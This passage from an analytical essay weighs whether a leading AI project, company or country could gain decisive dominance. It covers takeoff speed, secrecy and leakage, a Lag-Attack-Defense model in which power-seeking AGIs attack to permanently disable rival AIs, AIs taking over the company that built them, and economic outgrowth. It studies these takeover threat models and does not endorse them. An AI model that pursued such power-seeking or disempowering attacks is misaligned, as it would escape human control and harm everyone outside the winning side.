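At the slow end of Christiano's range, a leader with a 10% share would have to keep its secrets for decades. Kokotajlo guessed, without giving a derivation, that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate. By this arithmetic, 30% is enough if progress is 30 times faster for three years, which makes 90 years of progress, but at 10 times faster the company would end the three years only 12 years ahead. Secretive rivals would shrink its lead. If the leader's secret discoveries amount to 30% of its progress and the follower's amount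 to 20% of the leader's progress, the leader's net advantage is 10%, the same as that of the leader with a 10% share.

In the table's two right-hand columns, a faster takeoff helps because it packs more progress into each year, not because speed itself matters. If AI goes from human level to its eventual plateau in a fixed number of steps, Y and the leader's final position are the same whether those steps take one year or ten.

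Readers of the *Review* disagreed about how much of the original post still held. One argued that the correction was minor, since a gradual takeoff can still end in dominance. Kokotajlo agreed that it can, but thought that his reasoning now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to keep a lead. The second reading seems more accurate, since the argument still allows for dominance but no longer gives much reason to expect it.

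### Leaks that keep their old pace

The simple formula leaves out leakage, which can make speed matter again. One reader suggested in a comment on the *Review* that research might accelerate much more than spying, theft and gossip, which depend on people and institutions. A project whose ability to keep secrets stayed roughly constant could then build up many more secret discoveries before its rivals got hold of them.

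The effect could be large. Suppose a leader with a 30% share starts three years ahead, and its secrets leak at a rate of 20% a year. At 10 times the old pace, it adds three years' worth of secret progress annually, and its lead can never exceed 15 years, because at that point it also loses three years' worth annually. At 100 times the old pace, it adds 30 years' worth annually, and its lead passes 30 years after about one year. If leaks also became ten times faster, the limit would again be 15 years. Speed helps the leader in this example only because leaks don't keep up, and how fast secrets would actually leak is an empirical question.

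Kokotajlo replied that this had been roughly his original thought and that it would definitely be a factor. He was unsure whether it could overcome the automatic shrinking of time leads, but he felt comfortable predicting that dominance is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations. His caution seems justified, because slow leaks protect only the leader's own discoveries, not the 90% that everyone can read, and public research speeds up along with everything else.

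### Companies and states

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the leader is a state or a company. Christiano grants that a major power could pull ahead, and do so faster as progress accelerates, but doubts that a company could. The argument from shares supports this distinction, since a large state can plausibly account for a third of the world's relevant research and a single firm usually can't. A state can also bear the cost of secrecy, because it can tax a booming economy to pay for a project that sells nothing.

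Kokotajlo answers that a company could capture its own government instead of fighting it. He bases this on his view that small groups commonly gain control of large ones. In the *Review* he adds that he usually imagines that AIs the company built or bought have already taken it over. He also suggests that a lead might lengthen because front-runners attract talent and investment, gain data as more people use their products, and often lobby for regulations that keep competitors out.

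Capturing a government would bypass some of Hanson's safeguards, since law and politics restrain a company less once it helps make them. But the captured state would still have to get far enough ahead of other states to dominate them. The company's probability of dominating is therefore the probability that it takes over the state multiplied by the probability that a state under its control then prevails. Christiano's concession concerns only the second probability.

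Kokotajlo's revised model makes leads hard to keep, but he admitted that this confused him, because the historical record as he reads it contains many sudden takeovers and a growing concentration of power. A reader of the *Review* mentioned the European empires, which were technologically ahead and, as a group, came close to dominating the world. One way to reconcile the model with this history is that European discoveries were public mainly among Europeans, so the powers that shared them kept each other in check while societies without ready access fell far behind. If so, the outcome of a takeoff depends heavily on who can read and use the public research, and a state or company that did a modest share of the work could still leave behind everyone without that access.

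An actor's share of AI research may also vary by field. Another commenter on the *Review* expected each new capability to improve in a burst, as researchers make the easy discoveries first, so that different actors would lead in different capabilities. Kokotajlo thought this might average out, since taking over the world probably requires many capabilities at once, but he wasn't sure. It would not average out if a single capability, such as hacking, were enough. A company with 5% of the world's AI research might have most of the research on that capability, and its overall share would then understate the risk.

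## The view that takeoff duration cancels out: lag, attack and defense times

Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the leader's head start. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead compare how quickly the leading AI system can attack with how soon the next one can defend itself. In their simplest model, if both systems take equally long to become dangerous, it makes no difference whether they need a week or ten years.

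The model is about artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. Each would benefit from removing any other system that could interfere with its plans. The first AGI therefore attacks as soon as it can, and the next, expecting this, prepares a defense as soon as it can.

### Why takeoff time drops out

The Lag-Attack-Defense model has four parameters, all of them lengths of time:

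- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts.
- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defense.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define takeoff more narrowly than most writers. It starts when an AGI first exists and ends when that system is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and execute an attack or a defense. The system may still be well short of superintelligence at that point. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense in place.

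Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike at time TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defense is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so we can subtract it:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defense takes 3. With a 30-day takeoff, the leader strikes on day 36 and the follower's defense would have been ready on day 93. With a 600-day takeoff, the leader strikes on day 606 and the defense would have been ready on day 663. The attack comes 57 days before the defense would be ready in both cases. On Bostrom's comparison, the two projects would overlap for most of the longer takeoff, but that doesn't help the follower in this example.

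The inequality favors the attacker, since a follower that can defend exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses by the length of the lag. It contains no measure of relative capability, so an attack succeeds if it comes before the defense is complete and fails otherwise, however much more capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it therefore makes no difference to who wins in their model if a takeoff that speeds up late widens the distance between projects, as Bostrom thought it would.

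This result depends on several assumptions besides equal takeoff times. There are only two AGIs, both know which is ahead, and the leader always attacks while the follower always defends. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. They meet only once, and they can't bargain instead of fighting.

### Two ways to get a probability

Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defense would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to handle the uncertainty. The simpler way is to judge only which is longest. The leader is certain to win if either a defense or the lag takes longer than an attack. In their example, a forecaster expects the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days, with a defense taking about half as long as an attack.

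| Order, longest to shortest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | 0.70 | One winner |
| Lag, defense, attack | 0.20 | One winner |
| Defense, attack, lag | 0.01 | One winner |
| Defense, lag, attack | 0.01 | One winner |
| Attack, lag, defense | 0.04 | Depends on the lengths |
| Attack, defense, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the lengths |

The probabilities of the orderings that guarantee a single winner add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader can also win when the attack takes longest. A 10-day attack succeeds if the lag is 7 days and the defense takes 6, for a total of 13, but not if the lag is 4 days and the defense takes 3, for a total of 7. The forecaster's probability of a single winner therefore lies between 0.92 and 1.

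Almost all of the 0.92 comes from orderings in which the lag is longest, so the figure mostly reflects the assumption that leads last months while attacks take days. It illustrates the method and shouldn't be quoted as a forecast.

The other method gives each time a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of spread). The leader wins if its margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero. If the three times are independent, the margin is also normal. In one example, the lag has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack time 30 and 3, and the defense time 3 and 1. Then

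mean margin = 15 + 3 − 30 = −12

standard deviation = √(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19 ≈ 4.36

The leader wins only if the margin is at least 12/4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 0.003. In the other example, the mean lag, attack and defense times are 60, 6 and 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The margin has a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the leader's probability of winning is almost exactly 1.

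Both results look decisive partly because the spreads are small. If the standard deviations of the lag and attack times in the 0.003 example are raised to 10, with the means unchanged, the probability of a single winner rises to about 20%. This figure is rough, because a normal distribution that wide gives the lag a 7% chance of being negative. A spread of 10 doesn't seem excessive for quantities that nobody has observed.

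### Whether attacks are quicker than defenses

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the lag and the defense time are both likely to exceed the attack time. They expect longer lags if few projects are competing or if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps. For attack and defense times, they rely on cybersecurity research, since they see cyberattacks as one of the main ways AI systems might fight.

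The central source is Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, which models the search for software flaws. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is called a zero-day. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D)/N

If a piece of software has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days, because the defender will probably have found different ones. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25, but at 90 the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

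An attacker that needs only one way in keeps its advantage for longer. If there are 100 flaws and the defender has found 50, the attacker must find 2 to expect one zero-day. If the defender has found 90, the attacker must find 10. It needs to find all 100 only when the defender has found 99.

This supports the idea that offense has the advantage at low levels of effort, but it doesn't establish that attacks take less time. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare what each side gets for its investment, and they deliberately set aside the advantage of moving first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that where offense has the advantage, investment improves attack times more than defense times. Even if so, attacks might still take longer if they took much longer to begin with.

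The formula also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but in practice fixing it takes time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company and about 50 partners used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. They reported more than 10,000 candidate flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported that the program had validated 1,726 of these candidates as real flaws, and that only 97 had been patched. These counts may not be reliable, because the security technologist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something suspicious about the data and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details.

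Attackers seem to be getting faster. Time to exploit measures how long after a patch's release attackers begin using the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives averages of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The averages presumably cover only flaws that someone exploited, so they overstate the danger of a typical flaw.

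Defense is often slower than attack today, but much of the delay comes from people who have to check, test and install patches. An AGI able to rewrite its own software might not have to wait for them. The attacker's task is also much harder in the model than in ordinary cybercrime, because the attacker must permanently disable a rival AI, not just break into a server.

It is also unclear which side further automation will help. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous, because better tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which favors the defender. In the long run, they think defenders would clearly have the advantage if their tools could find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves recommend that engineers find and patch flaws in an AGI before it has to defend itself, which would shorten its defense time.

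### Choices, uncertainty and several defenders

In the later versions of the model, the systems decide whether to attack. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

Suppose the leader values winning at 100, leaving the follower alone at 20, and a failed attack at 10. It will attack if its chance of success is above 11%. If retaliation by the follower and others would lower the value of a failed attack to −300, the threshold rises to 80%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Followers will almost always defend, since being disabled is so much worse than defending unnecessarily.

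Letting the follower attack as well changes little. If the leader chooses to defend, the follower's attack succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, so the lag makes the attack less likely to succeed. By attacking, the follower also risks having no defense if the leader attacks. But if neither system knows which is ahead, both have more reason to defend, because each might be the one about to be attacked.

Additional rivals make a single winner less likely. The leader must divide its resources among the attacks and still complete each one in less time than that rival's lag plus defense time. If it has a 90% chance against each of five rivals and the results are independent, its chance of beating all five is only 59%. But if the rivals run similar software, independence is doubtful because one flaw might expose them all, and the chance could then be close to 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore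 expect a more varied population of AGIs to be harder to dominate.

Both sides lose something by fighting, so two rational actors can often do better by agreeing to whatever settlement a fight would have produced. The political scientist James Fearon identified two common reasons why they fight anyway. They have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they can't trust each other to keep the agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both apply here. A follower gains little by making concessions if the leader will still want to attack afterward. But if the leader had enough to gain from trade with the follower, it might keep an agreement, and both would survive. Goldstein's later paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same reasoning to conflict between AI and people, where information failures are especially likely because an AI's capabilities are hard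 to measure.

### How duration comes back in

Takeoff time cancels only if it is the same for both systems. If it differs, the leader wins when

AT < LT + DT + (follower's TT − leader's TT)

Suppose the follower needs only 80% as long as the leader to complete takeoff, perhaps because it can copy some of the leader's work. If the lag is still 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defense time 3 days, the result depends entirely on how long takeoff lasts.

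| Leader's takeoff | Follower's takeoff | Leader's head start at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 24 days | 54 days | Leader wins |
| 300 days | 240 days | None | Both survive |
| 600 days | 480 days | Follower is 60 days ahead | Follower wins |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider unequal takeoff times near the end of their draft. Their example is an "alignment tax", where a system built to share human values might be slightly less capable than one built without that constraint. They call the necessary changes relatively minimal and prefer the simpler version with equal times because it needs fewer estimates. The changes to the algebra are minor, but they remove the reason for ignoring takeoff duration.

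Takeoff speed can also affect the attack and defense times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that both will be shorter if the first AGIs are very advanced when they finish takeoff, and longer if they have few resources. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51. The lag and defense together take 101 days, so the leader wins by a day. If scarce resources make both attack and defense take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days while the lag and defense together take 126, so the follower survives.

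The same thing happens in reverse if the systems work faster. If both plan and act m times as fast and the lag stays the same, the leader wins when

AT − DT < m × LT

In the example where the probability of a single winner was 0.003, the mean attack time exceeds the mean defense time by 27 and the mean lag is 15. Doubling the speed of attack and defense (and halving their standard deviations) raises that probability to about 0.67. But if an attack takes less time than a defense, the leader wins at any speed.

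Whether the lag stays the same depends on where the extra speed comes from. If a project speeds up only once its own AGI exists, as Yudkowsky expected, a follower that hasn't reached that point gets no help, so its lag doesn't shrink. If faster progress is available to everyone, as Hanson expected, the follower will start its takeoff sooner. If the lag shrank by the same factor as the attack and defense times, the outcome would be unchanged.

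Much of what Bostrom calls takeoff may happen after takeoff has ended in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense, because a system that can already plan an attack may still be far from superintelligence. How fast it improves from there affects how long its attack takes, so the duration of this part of takeoff doesn't cancel out.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a more capable attacker is more likely to succeed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing the fixed rule with a formula from the economics of conflict. If C₁ and C₂ are the computing resources that the leader and follower devote to the fight, one version puts the leader's chance of winning at

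C₁ʳ / (C₁ʳ + C₂ʳ)

where r sets how much an advantage in resources counts. Take r = 1 and let capability stand in for computing resources. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, the leader's peak ratio of 2.8 in a 24-month takeoff gives it a 74% chance of winning, and its peak of 64 in a 6-month takeoff gives it 98%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that on this approach the shape of the takeoff matters after all.

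They also mention a version based on the difference between C₁ and C₂ instead of the ratio, which can give very different results. Suppose the leader's C₁ grows from 2 to 20 while the follower's C₂ grows from 1 to 10. With r = 1, the ratio version gives the leader a 67% chance of winning throughout. With its scaling constant set to 1, the difference version gives the leader a chance of 1/(1 + e^(C₂ − C₁)), which rises from 73% to more than 99.9%. Even steady exponential growth would then eventually make a small lead in time decisive.

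The claim that takeoff duration is irrelevant is correct only as a fairly narrow point about cause and effect. A delay before either system can act has no effect if it is equally long for both and doesn't change the lag, the attack and defense times, or the systems' relative strength. But a forecaster who learns that takeoff will be fast usually learns something about those other quantities too. For example, a sudden jump in capability might produce both a short takeoff and a long lag.

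### From AI systems to states

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein didn't design the model for conflicts involving people. They doubt that it fits a war between AI and humanity, because humans have no takeoff and so no natural lag time, and because such a war would probably look more like a conventional one than a cyberattack. Two states racing to build AI do have a lag between them, so comparing attack time with lag plus defense time still makes sense. It is less clear that takeoff time cancels out, because a state can start defending itself before it has its own AGI.

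Suppose a rival government notices the leader's takeoff at the start and needs 180 days to protect itself with the people, networks and weapons it already has. The leader must finish its takeoff and its attack within those 180 days. If the attack takes 30 days, a leader with a 60-day takeoff finishes the attack on day 90, before the rival is protected. With a one-year takeoff, it can't finish until day 395, which is too late. Takeoff time now appears on only one side of the inequality, so a shorter takeoff helps the leader.

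Some states also have a deterrent in place before the race begins. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) attributes the absence of total war between the United States and the Soviet Union largely to each side's expectation that, if it attacked, the other would destroy it in a second strike. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a leader would have to disable or deter that second strike, which could take far longer than attacking an AI system's software. A state's defense is also less permanent than a defense in the model, which works against every later attack once completed. A rival that is safe from the leader's first AI-designed weapons may be vulnerable to the ones the leader builds a year later.

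## The view that the leader could outgrow everyone else

The country that leads in AI might come to dominate without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, by growing until it produces more than 99% of the world's output. Tom Davidson examines this scenario in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the argument speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

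### Why a larger economy might pull away

Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative sizes, as rival AI projects do. The US economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grew at the same rate, it would still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AGI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can't use extra output to manufacture extra workers today, but with AGI it could build more chips and robots, then use the output they produce to build still more.

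*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) used a similar feedback to explain why growth sped up over most of the last 10,000 years: rising output increased the population as well as capital and technology. Once people stopped having more children as they grew richer, extra output no longer added workers, and growth at the frontier has been roughly steady for 150 years.

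To illustrate the effect, Davidson gives every country the same hyperbolic equation,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k is a constant. On this curve a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two economies of size 2 and 1, with k = 0.02. They start out growing at 4% and 2% a year.

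| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 96% |

As with a follower in AI, the smaller economy loses ground in size even though it always stays exactly 25 years behind.

Growth has to become very fast before the leader's share of output gets close to 99%. In Davidson's example, the leader starts with 50% more output than its rival, which at 3% growth puts it 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times its rival's.

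How strongly growth depends on size also matters. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* gave a more general equation, in which the growth rate equals a constant times output raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and faster than exponential if B is above 0. Davidson's equation has B = 1, and in the example above the larger economy reaches 90% of the total after growing 8-fold. With B = 0.25, it has to grow about 224-fold to reach that share. Even a weak dependence on size therefore lets the leader pull away in theory, but growth might reach physical limits before the lead becomes large.

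Growth could also become very fast without larger economies growing faster than smaller ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with existing technology. This doubling time doesn't depend on the economy's size, so two fully automated economies would keep their relative sizes. The first to automate would keep only the advantage it gained by starting early, which Binder puts at four times its rival's production for a two-year head start. At that pace, a 128-fold advantage would take a seven-year head start. To reach it with a shorter head start, the leader would need doubling times that keep falling, which probably requires new technology that its rivals don't have.

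### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it grew entirely by its own efforts. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the remaining 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It also could not easily bargain for a larger share, because without a deal it would shrink toward irrelevance. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

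He finds it plausible that a lead in AI would take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, an eightfold increase. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 70% of world output. The same increase would give China two thirds.

But Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with only 8% of world output. In forecasts of AI's economic effects, the United States doesn't reach a majority either, unless AI can replace nearly all human labor. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects estimates from several studies, most of which assume that AI replaces labor only partly. The highest of these is a 45% increase in American output over ten years. Even if no other country gained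 anything from AI, that would raise the American share of world output from 25% to about 33%. The report also cites a calculation by Hanson in which AI can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year. If the United States grew at that rate and everyone else at 3%, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years. So to reach the majority Davidson describes, the leader would need nearly complete automation years before others get it.

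A bloc of countries might already be large enough. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, though without Australia their share would fall below half.

### The cost of separation

No country can make everything it needs. Semiconductor production depends on steps performed in many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned before it could produce more chips on its own. Davidson agrees that a sudden break in trade would be expensive, but in his hypothetical, where every country loses two thirds of its output, the leader still has more than half of what remains. The leader might also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate better terms.

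Such a loss matters less the faster the economy grows. Recovering from it takes about 1.6 doublings of output, which is 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, as it has in recent history, 19 months if it doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week. Davidson thinks a government might well accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for lasting economic dominance.

The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of output. If a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of it, while the others, who keep ASML and the main chip factories, lose only one third, the leader's share falls to 43% and the others can outgrow it. An AI economy also needs chips to grow, so losing access to them could lengthen the doubling time that was supposed to make the recovery quick.

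### Copying

One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) likewise model firms behind the frontier as able to adopt its techniques rapidly, limited by their capacity to absorb them.

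AI has already spread in this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build just by announcing the model and showing a graph of how its performance improved with more computation per answer. Customers who pay to use a model can train their own on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

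A small extension of Davidson's equation shows how much this matters. In the extended version, each country's growth rate depends on its own output plus some fraction of the other's, because each can use that fraction of what the other learns. The leader starts with 60% of the combined output.

| Fraction of the other's progress that each can use | Growth in combined output before the leader has 90% |
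|---|---|
| None | 11-fold |
| 25% | 37-fold |
| 50% | 455-fold |
| 90% | 5 million billion-fold |

The last figure is physically implausible. Davidson estimates that capturing all of the sun's energy would increase output about a billionfold. So with 90% sharing, growth would hit its limits long before the leader reached 90% of output. This holds even though the model favors the leader by assuming that copying is no easier for the follower than for the leader.

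Davidson expects a lot of copying by default. If American companies build AGI first, they will have a vast supply of mental labor, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. The AI will be most valuable when combined with these resources. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use German machines to build advanced robots. Those robots are then in Germany, where they build the next generation. A single American AI company might keep most of the profit, but if several compete for German customers, the German companies might keep it instead.

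To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that make both the seller and the buyer richer. Say the United States produces 60 and everyone else 40, and a set of sales adds 10 to American output and 20 to the others'. The American share falls from 60% to 54%. No company has a reason to care about that fall, and a ban would cost American companies revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the Trump administration as seeking global dominance through technology exports, which is close to the opposite of what Davidson's route requires. However, Binder mentions that the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

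Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country likely could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He sees two ways a government might make that effort. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI systems to run the state and block any trade that helped outsiders. More probably, the United States and its allies could extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same to outgrow the United States and its allies. Davidson is most uncertain about how strong the forces of diffusion will be after AGI, how hard they would be to block and how hard a country would try.

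Some technology spreads slowly even when nobody tries to block it. The blog ChatGDP reports that poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and its author expects productive uses of AI to reach them about ten years late. Automation needs expensive machines and reliable electricity, and it saves employers little where wages are low. These obstacles are a good reason to expect Mali to fall further behind the United States. They are a much weaker reason to expect the same of Germany or China, which have factories, engineers and capital, and which a leader would also have to outgrow.

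Diffusion also affects how much advantage an economic lead gives. The notes to a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The reasoning is presumably that output has doubled about every 30 years. But the US economy is three doublings larger than Britain's, which by this rule would put American technology 90 years ahead. It is not that far ahead, because British companies can buy or copy most of it. The rule could hold only for a leader that had already stopped rivals from copying its technology.

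### Splits within the winning bloc

Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. If people foresee this, many of them may prefer never to start excluding others.

Davidson offers several replies. A bloc might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. Its members might share an ideology that no smaller group within it could replace, or they might use AI to make binding promises not to split. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government power especially compelling.

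The reply about government power is the stronger of the two, but no single country has a majority today. An alliance of democracies barely has one, but its members have separate governments, and it would have to rely on shared ideology. Its smaller members would have good reason to ask what protects them once the outsiders no longer matter.

### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument doesn't depend on larger economies growing faster. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest would control far more resources than everyone else combined.

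It is unclear whether a leader could claim a larger share of the new resources than its share of world output. A country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others realized what was at stake. Davidson thinks arriving first might bring large advantages, but he leaves the question open.

A lead based only on better technology disappears once progress levels off. Dividing up the solar system would make a lead last longer, even if each country's share were proportional to its output. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output at the time of the division and gets 90% of the solar system. It would keep that share after everyone had the same technology, which is one way a decisive advantage could become permanent. This assumes that the others respect its claims, or can't challenge them, even after they catch up technologically.

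### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging competitors.

The company would then need more physical capital (factories, machines, buildings) than the rest of the world combined, before a competitor caught up in AI. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, which is far too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months, its stock would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

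Estimates based on existing technology are much slower than that. Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, which also counts savings from cheaper equipment and better production methods, gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling. At that rate, $1 trillion would become roughly $2 trillion to $5 trillion in nine months, and the company would have to keep its monopoly for about three to six years to pass $400 trillion.

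Davidson later edited the appendix to say that a company's chances were better than he had thought, because the relevant machines are those that AI could design after a *software intelligence explosion*, which needs no additional chips. Those machines could replicate much faster than the first ones built after AGI. In discussion with readers, he still said that he would bet against the company. It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help its competitors, but a government would have strong security reasons to intervene as the company's industrial power grew.

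### Whether a lead of months could be enough

Kokotajlo, whose 2019 essay argued that one project could dominate even in a gradual takeoff, thought Davidson was too worried about copying. In an exchange after the essay appeared, he returned to the idea that leaks and copying might not speed up along with research. If the leader is progressing 100 times as fast as before, a foreign company that needs a year to reverse-engineer a new product will end up with something 100 years out of date by the old pace of progress. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would replace the people who know the secrets, and spies couldn't take those jobs. Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start in the intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a head start of years would definitely be enough, and that one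 of months might be.

Davidson replied that copying should speed up too. A follower with advanced AI can use it to study the leader's products, and copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. He agreed that spying would decline, but he thought selling and publishing spread far more technology than spies do.

Much of this disagreement came from different assumptions about how capable the followers' AI would be. Davidson assumed that both sides had capable AI, perhaps because the leader's companies sell it abroad, while Kokotajlo assumed that the leader had superintelligence and the followers had much weaker systems. Davidson conceded that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. A follower might then copy too slowly to keep up.

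But Davidson also argued that the software explosion must eventually end, and that followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If the buildup of robots and factories still had years to run, they could catch up during that buildup, which would decide who produces the most. Kokotajlo agreed that followers could catch up in that case, but doubted that events would happen in that order. He expected the software explosion and the industrial buildup to overlap, so that by the time the followers' AI caught up, the leader would already have more than half of the capital that matters for further growth. He also argued that the leader could sabotage followers during the months when it alone had the best AI. Davidson considered prolonged sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

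How much a leader gains from a six-month lead depends heavily on its starting size. The figures below assume, in the leader's favor, that it reinvests everything, that all of its existing capital can take part in the doubling and that the rest of the world does not grow.

| Leader's initial share of the world's physical capital | Doublings needed to match the rest | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
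| 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| 5% | 4.2 | 1.4 months |
| 0.25% (the company with $1 trillion) | 8.6 | 3 weeks |

A country the size of the United States would need a pace slightly faster than the fast end of the four-to-eight-month range, and a small country or a company would need a far faster one. Growth would probably also start more slowly. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double at first, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough machine tools to build them quickly. *The industrial explosion* also predicts that physical growth will begin more slowly than the growth of AI, with AI systems directing human workers before robots replace them.

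Kokotajlo answers that superintelligent systems would not be limited to existing technology. He put the chance at between 5% and 50% that they could design and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months. If they could, the estimates from industrial data would be irrelevant, and a lead of months could be enough for a small country or a company to dominate.

Davidson raised another obstacle. The leader would go faster with help from companies such as ASML, but those companies could demand a large share of the gains, or wait six months and work with the follower. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could hack or buy ASML, or hire its suppliers. Davidson thought that hacking would fail, because ASML keeps its secrets on isolated machines and in its employees' heads, and that rebuilding its factories through its suppliers would take many months. A delay that long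 could use up a six-month lead.

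## The view that feedback matters more than the head start: RAND's simulations

Davidson's argument requires the leader to stop others from copying its technology. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma asks whether a leader could extend its lead even while its technology leaks to others. In his model of two blocs, the gaps between them in technology, AI use, hardware and capital affect one another. An early lead widens if these effects are strong and fades if they are weak.

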